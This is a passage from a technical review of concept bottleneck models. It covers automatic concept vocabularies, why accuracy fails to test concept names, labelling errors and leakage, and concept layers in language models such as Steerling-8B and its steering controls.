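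### Three ways to avoid labelling by hand

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) converts a trained network into a bottleneck model, using a direction in the embedding space for each concept. For "stripes", the developer can use Kim and colleagues' method to find a concept activation vector from images with and without stripes, which can come from a different dataset. If no labelled images exist, the text encoder of a vision-language model can turn the word "stripes" into a vector instead. The model projects each embedding onto these directions to get one score per concept, and the developer trains f on the scores. If z is (2, 1) and the direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. If the concept list is incomplete, the developer can add a residual predictor.

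*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes two other ways to find the directions. One takes the difference between the average embeddings of images with and without the concept, and the other factorises the embeddings into directions and labels them afterwards. In a newer version, *Concepts from Representations* (2026), an algorithm extracts concepts from the network's own embeddings, and a multimodal language model summarises and scores them. The method keeps a subset, rebuilds each image's embedding from a few of those concepts, and trains a linear classifier on the result.

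Label-free concept bottleneck models, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, need no concept labels from people at all. The steps are:

1. A language model, originally GPT-3, receives the class names and lists visual features of each class.
2. CLIP scores how well each phrase fits each training image.
3. A linear layer learns to reproduce those scores from z.
4. A sparse linear f, in which most weights are zero, learns to predict the class from the concept scores.

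The language model never receives the images, so its list can include things that no photograph shows. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from published concept lists for the bird photographs, including "loud, rasping voice", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse".

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces CLIP's scores with the output of Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts phrases. The detector draws a box around each concept it finds, and the method drops concepts that never get a box. This should remove features that can't be seen, although Debole and colleagues found "a loud caw" among the remaining concepts. For each training image, the detector searches only for concepts listed for that image's true class.

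Discover-then-name models, which Rao and colleagues introduced in 2024, find the concepts first. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each CLIP embedding from a few features out of a large dictionary. Each feature i has a vector dᵢ, which is what it contributes to the rebuilt embedding. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so the method can name the feature after the closest entry in a vocabulary:

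name of feature i = the phrase v with the highest cosine similarity between dᵢ and the text embedding of v

The developer then trains a linear f on the features. The same dictionary can serve many tasks because it doesn't depend on class names. But, as Debole and colleagues point out, nobody can choose its concepts in advance. A dermatologist who wants to use "irregular border" can do so only if the autoencoder finds it.

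### Accuracy of current versions

In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared nine such models on 11 datasets, using the same CLIP encoder for all. The table shows five of the methods. The linear probe is a black-box linear classifier trained directly on the embeddings.

| Model | Birds | ImageNet | Skin lesions | Average of 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
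| Linear probe | 67.4% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 76.3% |
| Label-free (2023) | 58.6% | 67.5% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Discover-then-name (2024) | 66.6% | 73.1% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| VLG-CBM (2024) | 68.0% | 65.7% | 79.8% | 75.8% |
| Partially shared (2026) | 70.1% | 74.0% | 83.4% | 78.4% |

Zhao and colleagues give the language model example photographs along with each class name, so its suggestions depend partly on the data. They also merge concepts that have nearly the same scores across all images. Their model used an average of 7,647 fewer concepts per dataset than the discover-then-name model.

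Other recent models are even more accurate. Tapli and colleagues report 86.7% on the birds and 92.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with published figures of 74.3% and 65.1% for the 2023 label-free model. Much of the gain on CIFAR-100 probably comes from a stronger image encoder.

By this measure, automatic vocabularies have closed the accuracy gap. However, the models could reach the same accuracy with the wrong concepts.

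### Why accuracy does not test the names

Let T be a matrix with k rows, one for each concept, so that the concept scores are Tz. Let Wz + b be any linear classifier on the embedding, such as the linear probe. Suppose T has full column rank, which means that two different embeddings never get identical scores. This requires at least as many concepts as embedding numbers (k ≥ d). The matrix

T⁺ = (TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀ

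then undoes T, because T⁺T is the identity matrix. If f has the weights WT⁺ and the constant b, its output is

WT⁺(Tz) + b = W(T⁺T)z + b = Wz + b

A linear f can therefore reproduce every prediction of any linear classifier on z, whatever the rows of T mean.

For example, a black box might compute its "dog" score as 3z₁ + z₂ from an embedding of two numbers, z₁ and z₂. If the concept scores are z₁ + z₂ for "fur" and z₁ − z₂ for "wheels", f can compute the dog score as 2 × fur + wheels. If the concepts are instead two terms from Roman law, "contract" with the score 2z₁ + z₂ and "heir" with z₁ + z₂, f can compute the same dog score as 2 × contract − heir. Both models make the same predictions as the black box, but neither gives a useful explanation of them.

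This is the "linearity problem" of Tapli and colleagues, and it explains why their linear models stayed accurate with random strings as concepts. The problem also affects models with fewer than d concepts, because f has to recover only the directions that W uses. A classifier for ten classes uses at most ten directions. If training on class labels has shaped T, ten concepts can be enough to reproduce the whole classifier.

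For random concepts, Srivastava and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared error of the best linear f when it imitates a single black-box score with weights w:

error ≤ λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² for k < d, and error = 0 for k ≥ d

Here λ is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction. With half as many random concepts as the embedding has dimensions, the bound is half what it would be with no concepts.

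In practice, even fewer random concepts may be enough. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that embeddings tend to lie close to a surface with far fewer than d dimensions. If they lie exactly in a flat space of m dimensions, m random concepts are enough to recover them. Passing the scores through an invertible curve, such as a sigmoid, doesn't prevent this, because a flexible f can undo the curve.

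Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested random directions on CIFAR-100. As they added more directions, accuracy rose towards that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Post-hoc, label-free and VLG-CBM models with meaningful concept lists were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random directions.

In discover-then-name models, the features get their names after they are learned, so a developer could shuffle the names without changing any predictions. Since the autoencoder learns to preserve the embedding, we would expect high accuracy from its features whatever their names.

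### Irrelevant words and a limit of five concepts

One response is the second layer that Tapli and colleagues added to g, which makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts. They also propose a check developers can run before training. For each image, a vision-language model scores every concept, and the 100 highest scores are converted to probabilities that add up to 1. The entropy of these probabilities is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum, ln 100 (about 4.61), when all 100 probabilities are equal.

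On ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for concepts GPT-3 wrote for the task, 4.50 for words from a Wikipedia page on Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The gap was smaller for the bird photographs, where the human-annotated attributes scored 4.31 and the Roman law terms 4.49. The check can reject an irrelevant list, but a relevant list with inaccurate scores could still pass.

Srivastava and colleagues instead limit the number of non-zero weights in f. In the derivation above, f can give every concept a weight for every class, so they count the average number of non-zero weights per class and compare models at the same count. The table shows accuracy at an average of five, which they chose because a person can easily inspect five concepts. The first four columns use a CLIP encoder, and the last uses an encoder already trained on the bird photographs.

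| Concepts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds | Birds, bird-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 67.6% | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| Label-free | 84.1% | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |

The five-concept limit distinguishes named concepts from random ones with a CLIP encoder, but not with the bird-trained encoder, where random directions beat the label-free model by 15 points. The bird-trained encoder has already learned to separate the species, so almost any direction through its embeddings probably helps distinguish some of them. A good result with five concepts is therefore more convincing when the encoder has not been trained on the task.

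The limit also makes explanations more faithful to how the model makes its predictions. Developers often show a user only the five largest contributions to a prediction. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed. The same deletion changed 81% of predictions for LaBo, another 2023 system that passes CLIP's similarity scores directly to f. It changed only 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which they had trained with the limit.

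However, five concepts per class can still carry information about the class. Grounding DINO searches only for concepts on the true class's list, so a concept listed for one species cannot be marked as present in a photograph of another. This lets g fit the training labels by recognising the species instead of the feature. Zhao and colleagues' concept labels have the same weakness, since an image can be labelled with a concept only if the concept belongs to its class. Limiting the number of weights does not fix this problem, which resembles the one with the majority-vote bird labels.

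### Whether the scores match what people see

Researchers have to compare the scores with human labels to check whether the names are right. Debole and colleagues did this on three datasets. The models had to detect a red, pill-shaped object in artificial pictures of coloured objects, predict the recorded gender of celebrities from photographs, and name the species in the bird dataset. Every model used the concepts that people had already labelled in each dataset (42, 39 and 112, respectively), so no model had a better list than another.

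For each dataset, the table gives the F1 score for the label, then a score for the concepts.

| Source of concept labels | Objects | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (standard bottleneck) | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CLIP (label-free) | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| CLIP (LaBo) | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
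| LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |

The paper describes the concept score as an AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5. Many of the values are far below that, so it is safer to use them to compare models than to rely on the absolute numbers. The label-free model detected red pills almost as well as the standard bottleneck, even though its scores for colours and shapes were much worse. On the celebrity photographs, it had the best label score of all the models but a much lower concept score than the standard bottleneck.

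The vision-language models made many of these errors when they labelled the training images. On the artificial pictures, only 32% of CLIP's "yes" answers were right (a precision of 0.32), and it found only 30% of the concepts present (a recall of 0.30). Debole and colleagues reason that the models must have encountered colours and shapes before, and suggest that they mislabelled these pictures because the pictures look too unlike the photographs they were trained on. LLaVA was the best annotator for the celebrity images, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67.

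Grounding DINO reached 0.97 and 0.90 on the birds, but these high scores may come partly from the procedure. If the detector searched only for attributes of the true species, as in the original method, its detections would tend to agree with the bird labels, which are also set by species.

Across 75 trained models, those with less accurate concepts also mixed information about different concepts more. On the celebrity photographs, Debole and colleagues measured another fault, leakage, by testing how much better a linear classifier could predict the label from the models' concept values than from the true ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage was 0.41 for the standard bottleneck, 0.53 for the label-free model and 0.92 for VLG-CBM.

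The label-free and VLG-CBM models were less accurate on the birds than their developers had reported. These versions used 112 concepts, whereas the originals used 370 and 723 respectively. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list lets through more information about the label, which also follows from the derivation above.

### Random and systematic errors

Schmalwasser and colleagues explain why some labelling errors do more damage than others. They used artificial pictures in which each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, which together determine which of 36 classes it belongs to. After training each bottleneck in the usual way, they replaced f with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. If each concept score measures the concept it is named after, the correct rule should work at least as well as the trained f.

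| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained f | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Every model solved the task almost perfectly with its trained f, so task accuracy revealed none of the problems. Grounding DINO's result also shows that average concept accuracy can be misleading. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a detector that rarely finds anything can be right 85% of the time and still detect almost none of the concepts the correct rule needs.

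Random errors did little harm. If a quarter of the labels for "striped" are wrong at random, g learns a value near 0.75 for striped pictures and near 0.25 for the others, both on the correct side of 0.5. A vision-language model's mistakes, however, follow a pattern. If it labels every picture that contains water as having a boat, g learns to detect water and outputs that as "boat", and more training images won't help.

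Schmalwasser and colleagues measure this by calculating how strongly a labelling model's errors correlate with the numbers in the embedding. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. They suggest ranking labelling models by this correlation, but on their pictures that would put Grounding DINO first, and its concepts were the least usable with the correct rule. A developer would therefore also need to check the size and kind of errors, and calculating any of these requires some true labels.

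The second row of the table shows a risk for post-hoc models, which often learn their concept directions from a separate collection of images. Even if the labels in that collection are perfect, the direction for "striped" can fail on the images the model is meant for. A developer can estimate this risk without concept labels from the new task by training a classifier to tell these images from the collection and calculating 2(1 − 2ε) from its error rate ε. The result is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never makes a mistake. In the experiments, this number correlated at more than 0.9 with how badly the concept directions transferred.

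### Choosing a few concepts for each task

Large automatic vocabularies are also tedious to check. AnyBottle, the method by Stammer and colleagues described earlier, builds a short list by adding one autoencoder feature at a time. In each round, it fits the chosen concepts to the outputs of a black box and calculates R, the part of those outputs that they don't explain. It looks for candidates in the parts of images that influence the black box but not yet the bottleneck. For each candidate j, with values cⱼ over all the images, it computes

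score = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ ÷ ‖cⱼ‖

and adds the candidate with the highest score. In one round, for example, the method added a feature for toothed chains, which improved its recognition of chainsaws.

On five of six image datasets, the method used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the full dictionary. When Stammer and colleagues chose the features at random, the average number of concepts needed rose from 145 to 231, and the gap behind the black box grew from 0.4 to 2.1 points. The final model can also stop early on easy images. It needed two concepts to identify a gorilla with 90% confidence, but 14 to reach 95% for a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

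The model had more difficulty with skin lesions, needing 135 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%. This is discouraging for medicine, where a short list would be most valuable.

AnyBottle doesn't rely on a language model to guess concepts from class names, and it removes most of the redundancy. It can't supply a concept missing from the autoencoder's dictionary. Having few concepts doesn't prove that they are the right ones, since a classifier for ten classes needs at most ten directions. A short list does make it possible to check the names properly. An automated agent can propose a name and test it by generating or editing images, for instance to see whether a feature responds to colour or to shape. Stammer and colleagues say that a person should still review the results, and that verifying the agent's names remains an open problem.

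### Captions in place of a list

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) use no concept list. A multimodal language model writes five captions for each image, prompted to include details such as colour, shape and texture. A filter replaces class names and broader category names with a neutral term such as "the object". A separate text classifier, which never receives the image, predicts the class from each caption, and the model averages the five results.

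The method extracts the concepts last. For each caption, it finds phrases that seem to influence the classifier, deletes them one at a time and records how much the score for the correct class falls. It then groups similar phrases from all the captions for a class.

Using the captions, the model was 76.9% accurate on the birds and 73.9% on ImageNet. It reached only 84.2% on photographs of flowers, while most bottlenecks that use image embeddings scored above 94%, so the captions evidently left out details that matter for identifying flowers.

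With captions, the language model can mention features that nobody thought to list in advance. Captions also block the linear bypass, because f receives words instead of a transformed embedding. Leakage is still possible, although Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free by construction. The classifier can't train the captioning model to hide information in its wording, but if the captioning model recognises a bird's species, it may describe the species' usual leg colour even when the legs are out of view. Deleting the species name doesn't remove that description. The text classifier could also learn from habits of phrasing unrelated to the features described. Measuring how often people agree with the captions would be a better test than inspecting the architecture.

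To test corrections, the researchers took the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong and added one phrase to each caption. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5% on the birds, with similar gains on flowers and CIFAR-100. But the phrase was always the top-ranked concept for the image's true class, so it strongly hinted at the answer. A user who doesn't know the species would have to choose a phrase by looking at the bird. Captions can also be ambiguous about what they leave out. If a caption doesn't mention a bone spur, a radiologist can't tell whether the model found none or described something else, whereas a fixed list that includes bone spurs has a value for them either way.

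### Concepts for parts of an image

*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) links concepts to parts of an image. It uses a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 concepts, trained on small image patches instead of whole images. Each patch activates about 12 concepts, so a user can see where in the image each one applies. The concepts can also help to outline objects and write captions. For example, suppressing "cake" removes the cake from a caption but keeps the mention of the drink beside it.

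The researchers also improved the naming step. Their autoencoder learns general concepts first, and later concepts add detail. The vector for "leatherback turtle" may therefore contain only what distinguishes leatherbacks from other turtles, which makes the vector hard to name. If "turtle" is nearly always active in the patches where "leatherback turtle" is active, the method treats "turtle" as the parent concept. It then adds the two vectors and looks for the phrase closest to the sum.

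On ImageNet, the model was 78.9% accurate, compared with 80.2% for a linear probe. On scenes from Places365, it scored 55.4% and the probe 55.1%. For the reasons given above, these figures are weak evidence about the names, and the user study is better evidence. Five people rated each of about 1,000 concepts by looking at the images and regions that activated it most. They judged more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent. People also wrote their own short names, which resembled the automatic ones more closely than randomly drawn names did. That is an easy test to pass, and the researchers acknowledge that naming could still improve.

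In idw's press release *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), Jonas Fischer, who leads the group, said that people need to know what a decision is based on to check whether it is "correct for the right reasons". Working on patches helps because a user can at least see that "beak" refers to the bird's head. It also reduces the risk of treating cows and fields as related concepts only because they appear in the same photographs. But a concept can be located correctly but given the wrong name, and one that the underlying CLIP network never learned will not appear among the 8,192.

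### A small amount of expert labelling

Debole and colleagues suggest asking people to label the concepts that vision-language models get wrong, instead of waiting for better models. The experiment with artificial pictures gives indirect but encouraging evidence for this. True labels on the right kind of image gave perfect concepts, and labels with 25% random errors were nearly as good. A few hundred labels from a hospital's own scans may therefore be more useful than a large collection from elsewhere, even if the doctors are sometimes careless. But real scans are much harder to label than coloured shapes, and doctors can also make systematic mistakes.

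Fitting a cut-off to expert labels can't make up for scores that contain too little information. Debole and colleagues used images with human labels to fit a cut-off for each concept, so that CLIP's similarity scores could be turned into yes-or-no answers. On the birds, CLIP's precision was still only 0.53 and its recall 0.58. In such cases, the developer has to retrain g on the new labels or drop the concept.

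Checking a vocabulary takes fewer labels than training on it. If an expert labels 100 randomly chosen images for one concept, the measured accuracy will be within about ten percentage points of the true figure, with 95% confidence. For a rare concept, a model that always outputs "no" would look accurate on a random sample, so it is better to check 100 images that the model marked "yes" and 100 that it marked "no". At that rate, a list of 20 concepts would take 4,000 judgements, while the full Max Planck vocabulary would take more than 1.6 million. A short list is therefore much easier to verify, but these checks do not show whether it is long enough for the task.

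## Concept bottlenecks in language and generative models

The models described so far choose one label or estimate one number. A generator produces a whole paragraph, image or protein sequence, which no short list of concepts can determine. Suppose a model writes reports on knee x-rays, and its writing stage receives only ten yes-or-no findings. Those findings have 1,024 possible combinations, so apart from random variation the model can write at most 1,024 different reports. The concepts therefore fail the completeness condition, and designers have to give the generator a side channel, which is optional in a classifier, to carry the information the concepts leave out.

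### Text with a single label

Text classification still fits the original design. A film review, for example, gets a single label, positive or negative, so g can be a language model that scores concepts such as "praise for the acting", and f can be a weighted sum of those scores. Even so, Moreau and colleagues count only a few bottleneck methods for text.

Labelling again takes the most resources. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes two earlier systems. The first, the Text Bottleneck Model, has GPT-4 label the concepts. This takes several queries per text, which limited the system to samples of 250 texts. The second uses ChatGPT to extend and label a list of human-written concepts, then builds the bottleneck on the smaller language models GPT-2 and BERT.

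The 2024 paper replaces those queries with a model that scores how close each text is in meaning to each concept. It then sets a score to zero if the concept belongs to a different class from the text's true label. This removes some errors but, as in VLG-CBM, adds information about the class to the concept labels.

Bhan and colleagues designed CT-CBM in 2025 to make the concept set more complete. The method uses a small language model to label concepts without human help, and keeps adding concepts that matter to the classifier and that g can detect in the text. They report more complete concept sets and more accurate concept detection than competing methods. A natural way to assess completeness for a classifier is to compare its accuracy with that of the same language model without a bottleneck. However, leakage can also raise a bottleneck model's accuracy to that level.

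### Adding a concept layer to a generator

Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck generative models for images. These models have a concept layer in the middle of the network, so one part of the generator computes the concepts and another turns them into an image. A vector of unnamed features passes through the same layer and supplies the rest of the image's content. Training penalises overlap between the directions of the named and unnamed vectors to keep them separate. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) explains that the method works with three families of image generator and that a user can control the image by changing a concept. In the original experiments, steering through the concept layer beat every baseline, in some cases by a factor of ten.

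The protein paper adapts concept bottlenecks to sequences in which each token stands for part of a protein. It relies on labelled concepts because proteins have no equivalent of CLIP.

Training an image generator from scratch takes a lot of compute, so *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adds the concepts to one that is already trained. Compared with the earlier approach, its methods train 4 to 15 times faster, need few or no concept labels, and steer 25% better on average.

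*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* puts the concept layer near the end of a language model. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its main network, the transformer, computes a list of numbers called the hidden state. Normally, a final linear layer called the output head turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token. In this design, the concept layer sits between the transformer and the output head, alongside a layer of unnamed units. The head receives the outputs of both layers.

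To keep a concept such as "positive" out of the unnamed units, the researchers train a small classifier to predict the concept from those units, and train the units to make that prediction fail. This makes steering more reliable. But the concepts in these generation tests were broad categories such as sentiment or news topic. Changing them can turn a review from negative to positive, but they explain little about why the model produced one word rather than another.

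### The three parts of Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, co-founded by Ismail and Adebayo, has taken the approach furthest. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a language model with about eight billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Most of the information below about the model's performance comes from the company.

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which means it fills in masked tokens instead of always writing the next one. It works through the text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within each block in any order. The company chose this design partly because a concept usually spans several tokens.

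Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the technical report, describes how the model divides each hidden state h:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where ε = h − k̂ − û

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of learned vectors, one for each of 33,732 known concepts, which had names before training. Each weight is between 0 and 1. û is the same kind of sum over 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learns on its own. The remainder, ε, is whatever k̂ and û don't capture. In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute at each position.

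The labels for the known concepts come from an automated system called Atlas, which tagged about 11 billion passages. To check its names, the company showed nine people the most typical words for 100 concepts. Of their responses, 55% rated the words as forming a recognisable concept and 17% rated them as incoherent. In a blind test on 34 concepts, Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. These results support the names in the library, but they don't test whether the model's values track the concepts. The company also reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in text, but this mostly measures agreement between two models because Atlas's labels come from another model.

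The discovered concepts get their names after training, much like the features of a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names each one from the tokens its vector promotes most. One concept covers British spelling, and another covers the word "you" in six languages. Most discovered concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a coherence measure calculated from the model's own numbers, while most known concepts scored between 0.35 and 0.45.

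### Whether it is still a bottleneck

Substituting the definition of ε into the first equation gives h̄ = h, as the technical report acknowledges. When nobody edits a concept, the output head receives the same hidden state as it would without a concept layer. Steerling splits the hidden state into parts but keeps all of them, so its output depends on k̂, û and ε together. It therefore isn't a bottleneck in the sense of y = f(g(x)). *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), which independently redraws the design, also classifies it as a residual model.

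This also limits what the company's "exact" attributions show. The head is linear, so each token's score is the sum of a contribution from every concept and one from the remainder. But the sum would be just as exact if the concepts were named at random, because the remainder makes up any difference.

The design therefore depends on training to move information out of the remainder. Training randomly switches the remainder off, 10% of the time at first and 30% later, so the head must learn to work without it. Another loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what the known ones miss. A further loss penalises correlation between the parts, although uncorrelated quantities can still share information.

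Leakage is a risk here too. To limit it, the company fed the head true concept labels instead of predicted ones, always at first and later half the time. In a smaller test model, phasing out the true labels completely didn't change accuracy, but the match between the concepts' names and the words they promoted stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when true labels were still used half the time. For the final model, the company waited until a later training stage to switch to using true labels half the time, and the match scored 3.77.

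Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described an earlier design that was closer to a real bottleneck. It had no remainder, so every prediction had to pass through known or discovered concepts. They reported almost no loss of accuracy. But in the later technical report's test at about one billion parameters, the model without a remainder levelled off at about 31% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, while the version with a remainder reached 36%. The company therefore kept the remainder.

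### How much the concepts contribute

For the final model, Guide Labs attributes 87.6% of the output to concepts, which leaves 12.4% for the remainder. For each token, it calculates

share = (|known| + |discovered|) ÷ (|known| + |discovered| + |remainder|)

where each term is that part's contribution to the token's score. The measure combines known and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much comes from the concepts whose names people can check against a definition fixed in advance.

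A high share also doesn't mean that the concepts determined the choice of word. Suppose the model is choosing between "rises" and "falls":

| Token | Known | Discovered | Remainder | Score | Concept share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| falls | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 90% |

The concepts account for 90% of each score, but they don't favour either word. The remainder alone makes "rises" about seven times as probable as "falls".

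Removing the remainder from the finished model is a better test, and the company reports that this has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is the strongest evidence that the concepts carry most of the useful information. It is consistent with the HellaSwag result above, because a model trained with a remainder may learn better concepts than one trained without it. But multiple-choice benchmarks are a weaker test than free writing, where a small change in the model's scores for the next word can alter every later sentence.

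### Accuracy compared with other language models

The technical report compares Steerling with other open models on seven tests. The last column is calculated from the same figures, without the two mathematics tests.

| Model | Training compute | Average of seven tests | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6% | 61.8% |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3% | 64.3% |
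| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8% | 66.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4% | 70.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0% | 71.1% |

Guide Labs says that Steerling beats models trained at comparable budgets. On average it beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but only because of its mathematics scores, and it trails LLaDA, which had a similar budget, by about ten points. Steerling's score on one mathematics test rose from 14.0% to 44.4% after a final stage of training with more mathematics and code, so the comparison reflects training data as well as architecture.

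In a fairer test, the company held the data and the transformer fixed and trained small models with and without the concept module at several compute budgets. The module increased prediction error by a small amount that didn't grow with scale. In a model with eight billion parameters, it accounts for about 4% of them. These results suggest that the three-part design adds little to prediction error or model size, but they don't show the same for a strict bottleneck, because the remainder lets these models keep information that the concepts miss.

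### Steering the text

To amplify a concept, Steerling doesn't simply raise its value in the concept layer. It adds the concept's vector, scaled to length 1, to the hidden state at several earlier layers of the transformer:

new hidden state = old hidden state + γ × concept vector

Researchers steer ordinary language models in much the same way, but they have to estimate the vector after training, whereas Steerling learns it as part of the model. Because the change passes through the rest of the transformer, it can also affect other concepts and the remainder.

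In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A separate language model scored the concept's presence and the text's quality, each from 0 to 2. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered the average quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

The technical report includes a more useful comparison against a prompt that simply names and describes the concept. These tests used 72 concepts. The harmonic mean in the last column is high only when both scores are high.

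| Version | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Before steering training, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before steering training, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After steering training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was much worse. It worked especially poorly for rarer concepts, roughly a third of which never became active at any strength. Guide Labs attributed these problems to the model never having encountered steering during training. Guide Labs then added four short training phases that rewarded the model for activating an injected concept and for producing words typical of it. Afterwards, steering worked about as well overall as prompting the original model.

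Suppression adds a step at the output:

new token score = old score − s × max(0, the token's alignment with the concept)

The user sets the strength s, which works partly as a vocabulary filter. A model that stops mentioning landlords may still use information about landlords to choose the rest of its answer.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies steering to harmful requests. Suppressing concepts and copying in the concept values of a refusal reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%. The company says this had a larger effect than fine-tuning a LLaMA model on 10,000 examples, but the two base models were different. Copying the values of "I cannot help with that" could also make the model refuse a harmless request, so someone still has to decide when to apply the method. The company says it has only begun to stress-test it.

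### Clarity and what an edit shows

*Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents a chat platform that gives invited users these controls. It runs a version of Steerling tuned to follow instructions. A user can click on a passage to see its main concepts and similar passages from the training data, or search for a concept to amplify or suppress. According to the technical report, the search for similar passages measures similarity, not cause, so the passages it finds may not be the source of the answer.

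In one demonstration, the user asks about African fauna and amplifies the concept "Marine Sea Life", and the new answer is about fish. Plant and Guo concede that a different prompt could often do the same. In another, the model describes a computer scientist as a man until the user suppresses "Person-Role Nouns". Plant and Guo conclude that people can be more confident in using the chatbot to support hiring. The example doesn't justify this, because a model can use gender-neutral wording and still rank women's applications lower. Testing for this bias would require comparing the model's decisions on applications that differ only in gender.

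The architecture does support a narrower conclusion about how much editing a concept changes an output score. Suppose "investing" has a value of 0.8, and each unit of it adds 2.5 to the score of "diversify". Setting the value to zero at the concept layer lowers that score by exactly 2.0, as long as the other parts, including the remainder ε, stay fixed. If the model recalculated ε after the edit, ε would cancel the change and the score would stay the same.

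That guarantee covers only one set of token scores. If steering produces a different word, that word becomes part of the context for later words, and their concepts can change too. Steering at earlier layers has no such guarantee even for the first word. An exact effect also doesn't prove that a concept's name is right. The technical report describes a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. Its contribution to the score would be correct, but its name would leave out the gender information.

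A comment in the forum thread *Steerling-8B* goes further and suggests that training concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This is too strong for the last step, because the concepts do enter the score there. But the transformer has done most of its computation by then, and the concept layer doesn't explain how the transformer arrived at the concept values. Guide Labs itself describes Steerling as "not a fully transparent model".

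### Tests by outside researchers

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) used Steerling's attributions to study why examples in a prompt made the model's answers to health questions more overconfident. The largest changes were in general concepts about procedures and reasoning, not in medical ones. This result could help a developer decide what to investigate, but the experiment relies on the attributions without testing whether they are right.

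*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tests whether people can use a model's concepts to correct its mistakes, which was the original purpose of a concept bottleneck. The researchers replaced Steerling's predicted concept values with chosen ones, and tried other methods on Qwen 2.5, an ordinary language model. They concluded that such methods could not correct the models' errors, even when the internal representations were nearly perfect. The paper describes Steerling's 33,732 concepts as medical, but the library covers general topics, so it may have lacked the distinctions that the corrections needed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a concept that can change a text's topic can also correct a wrong answer.
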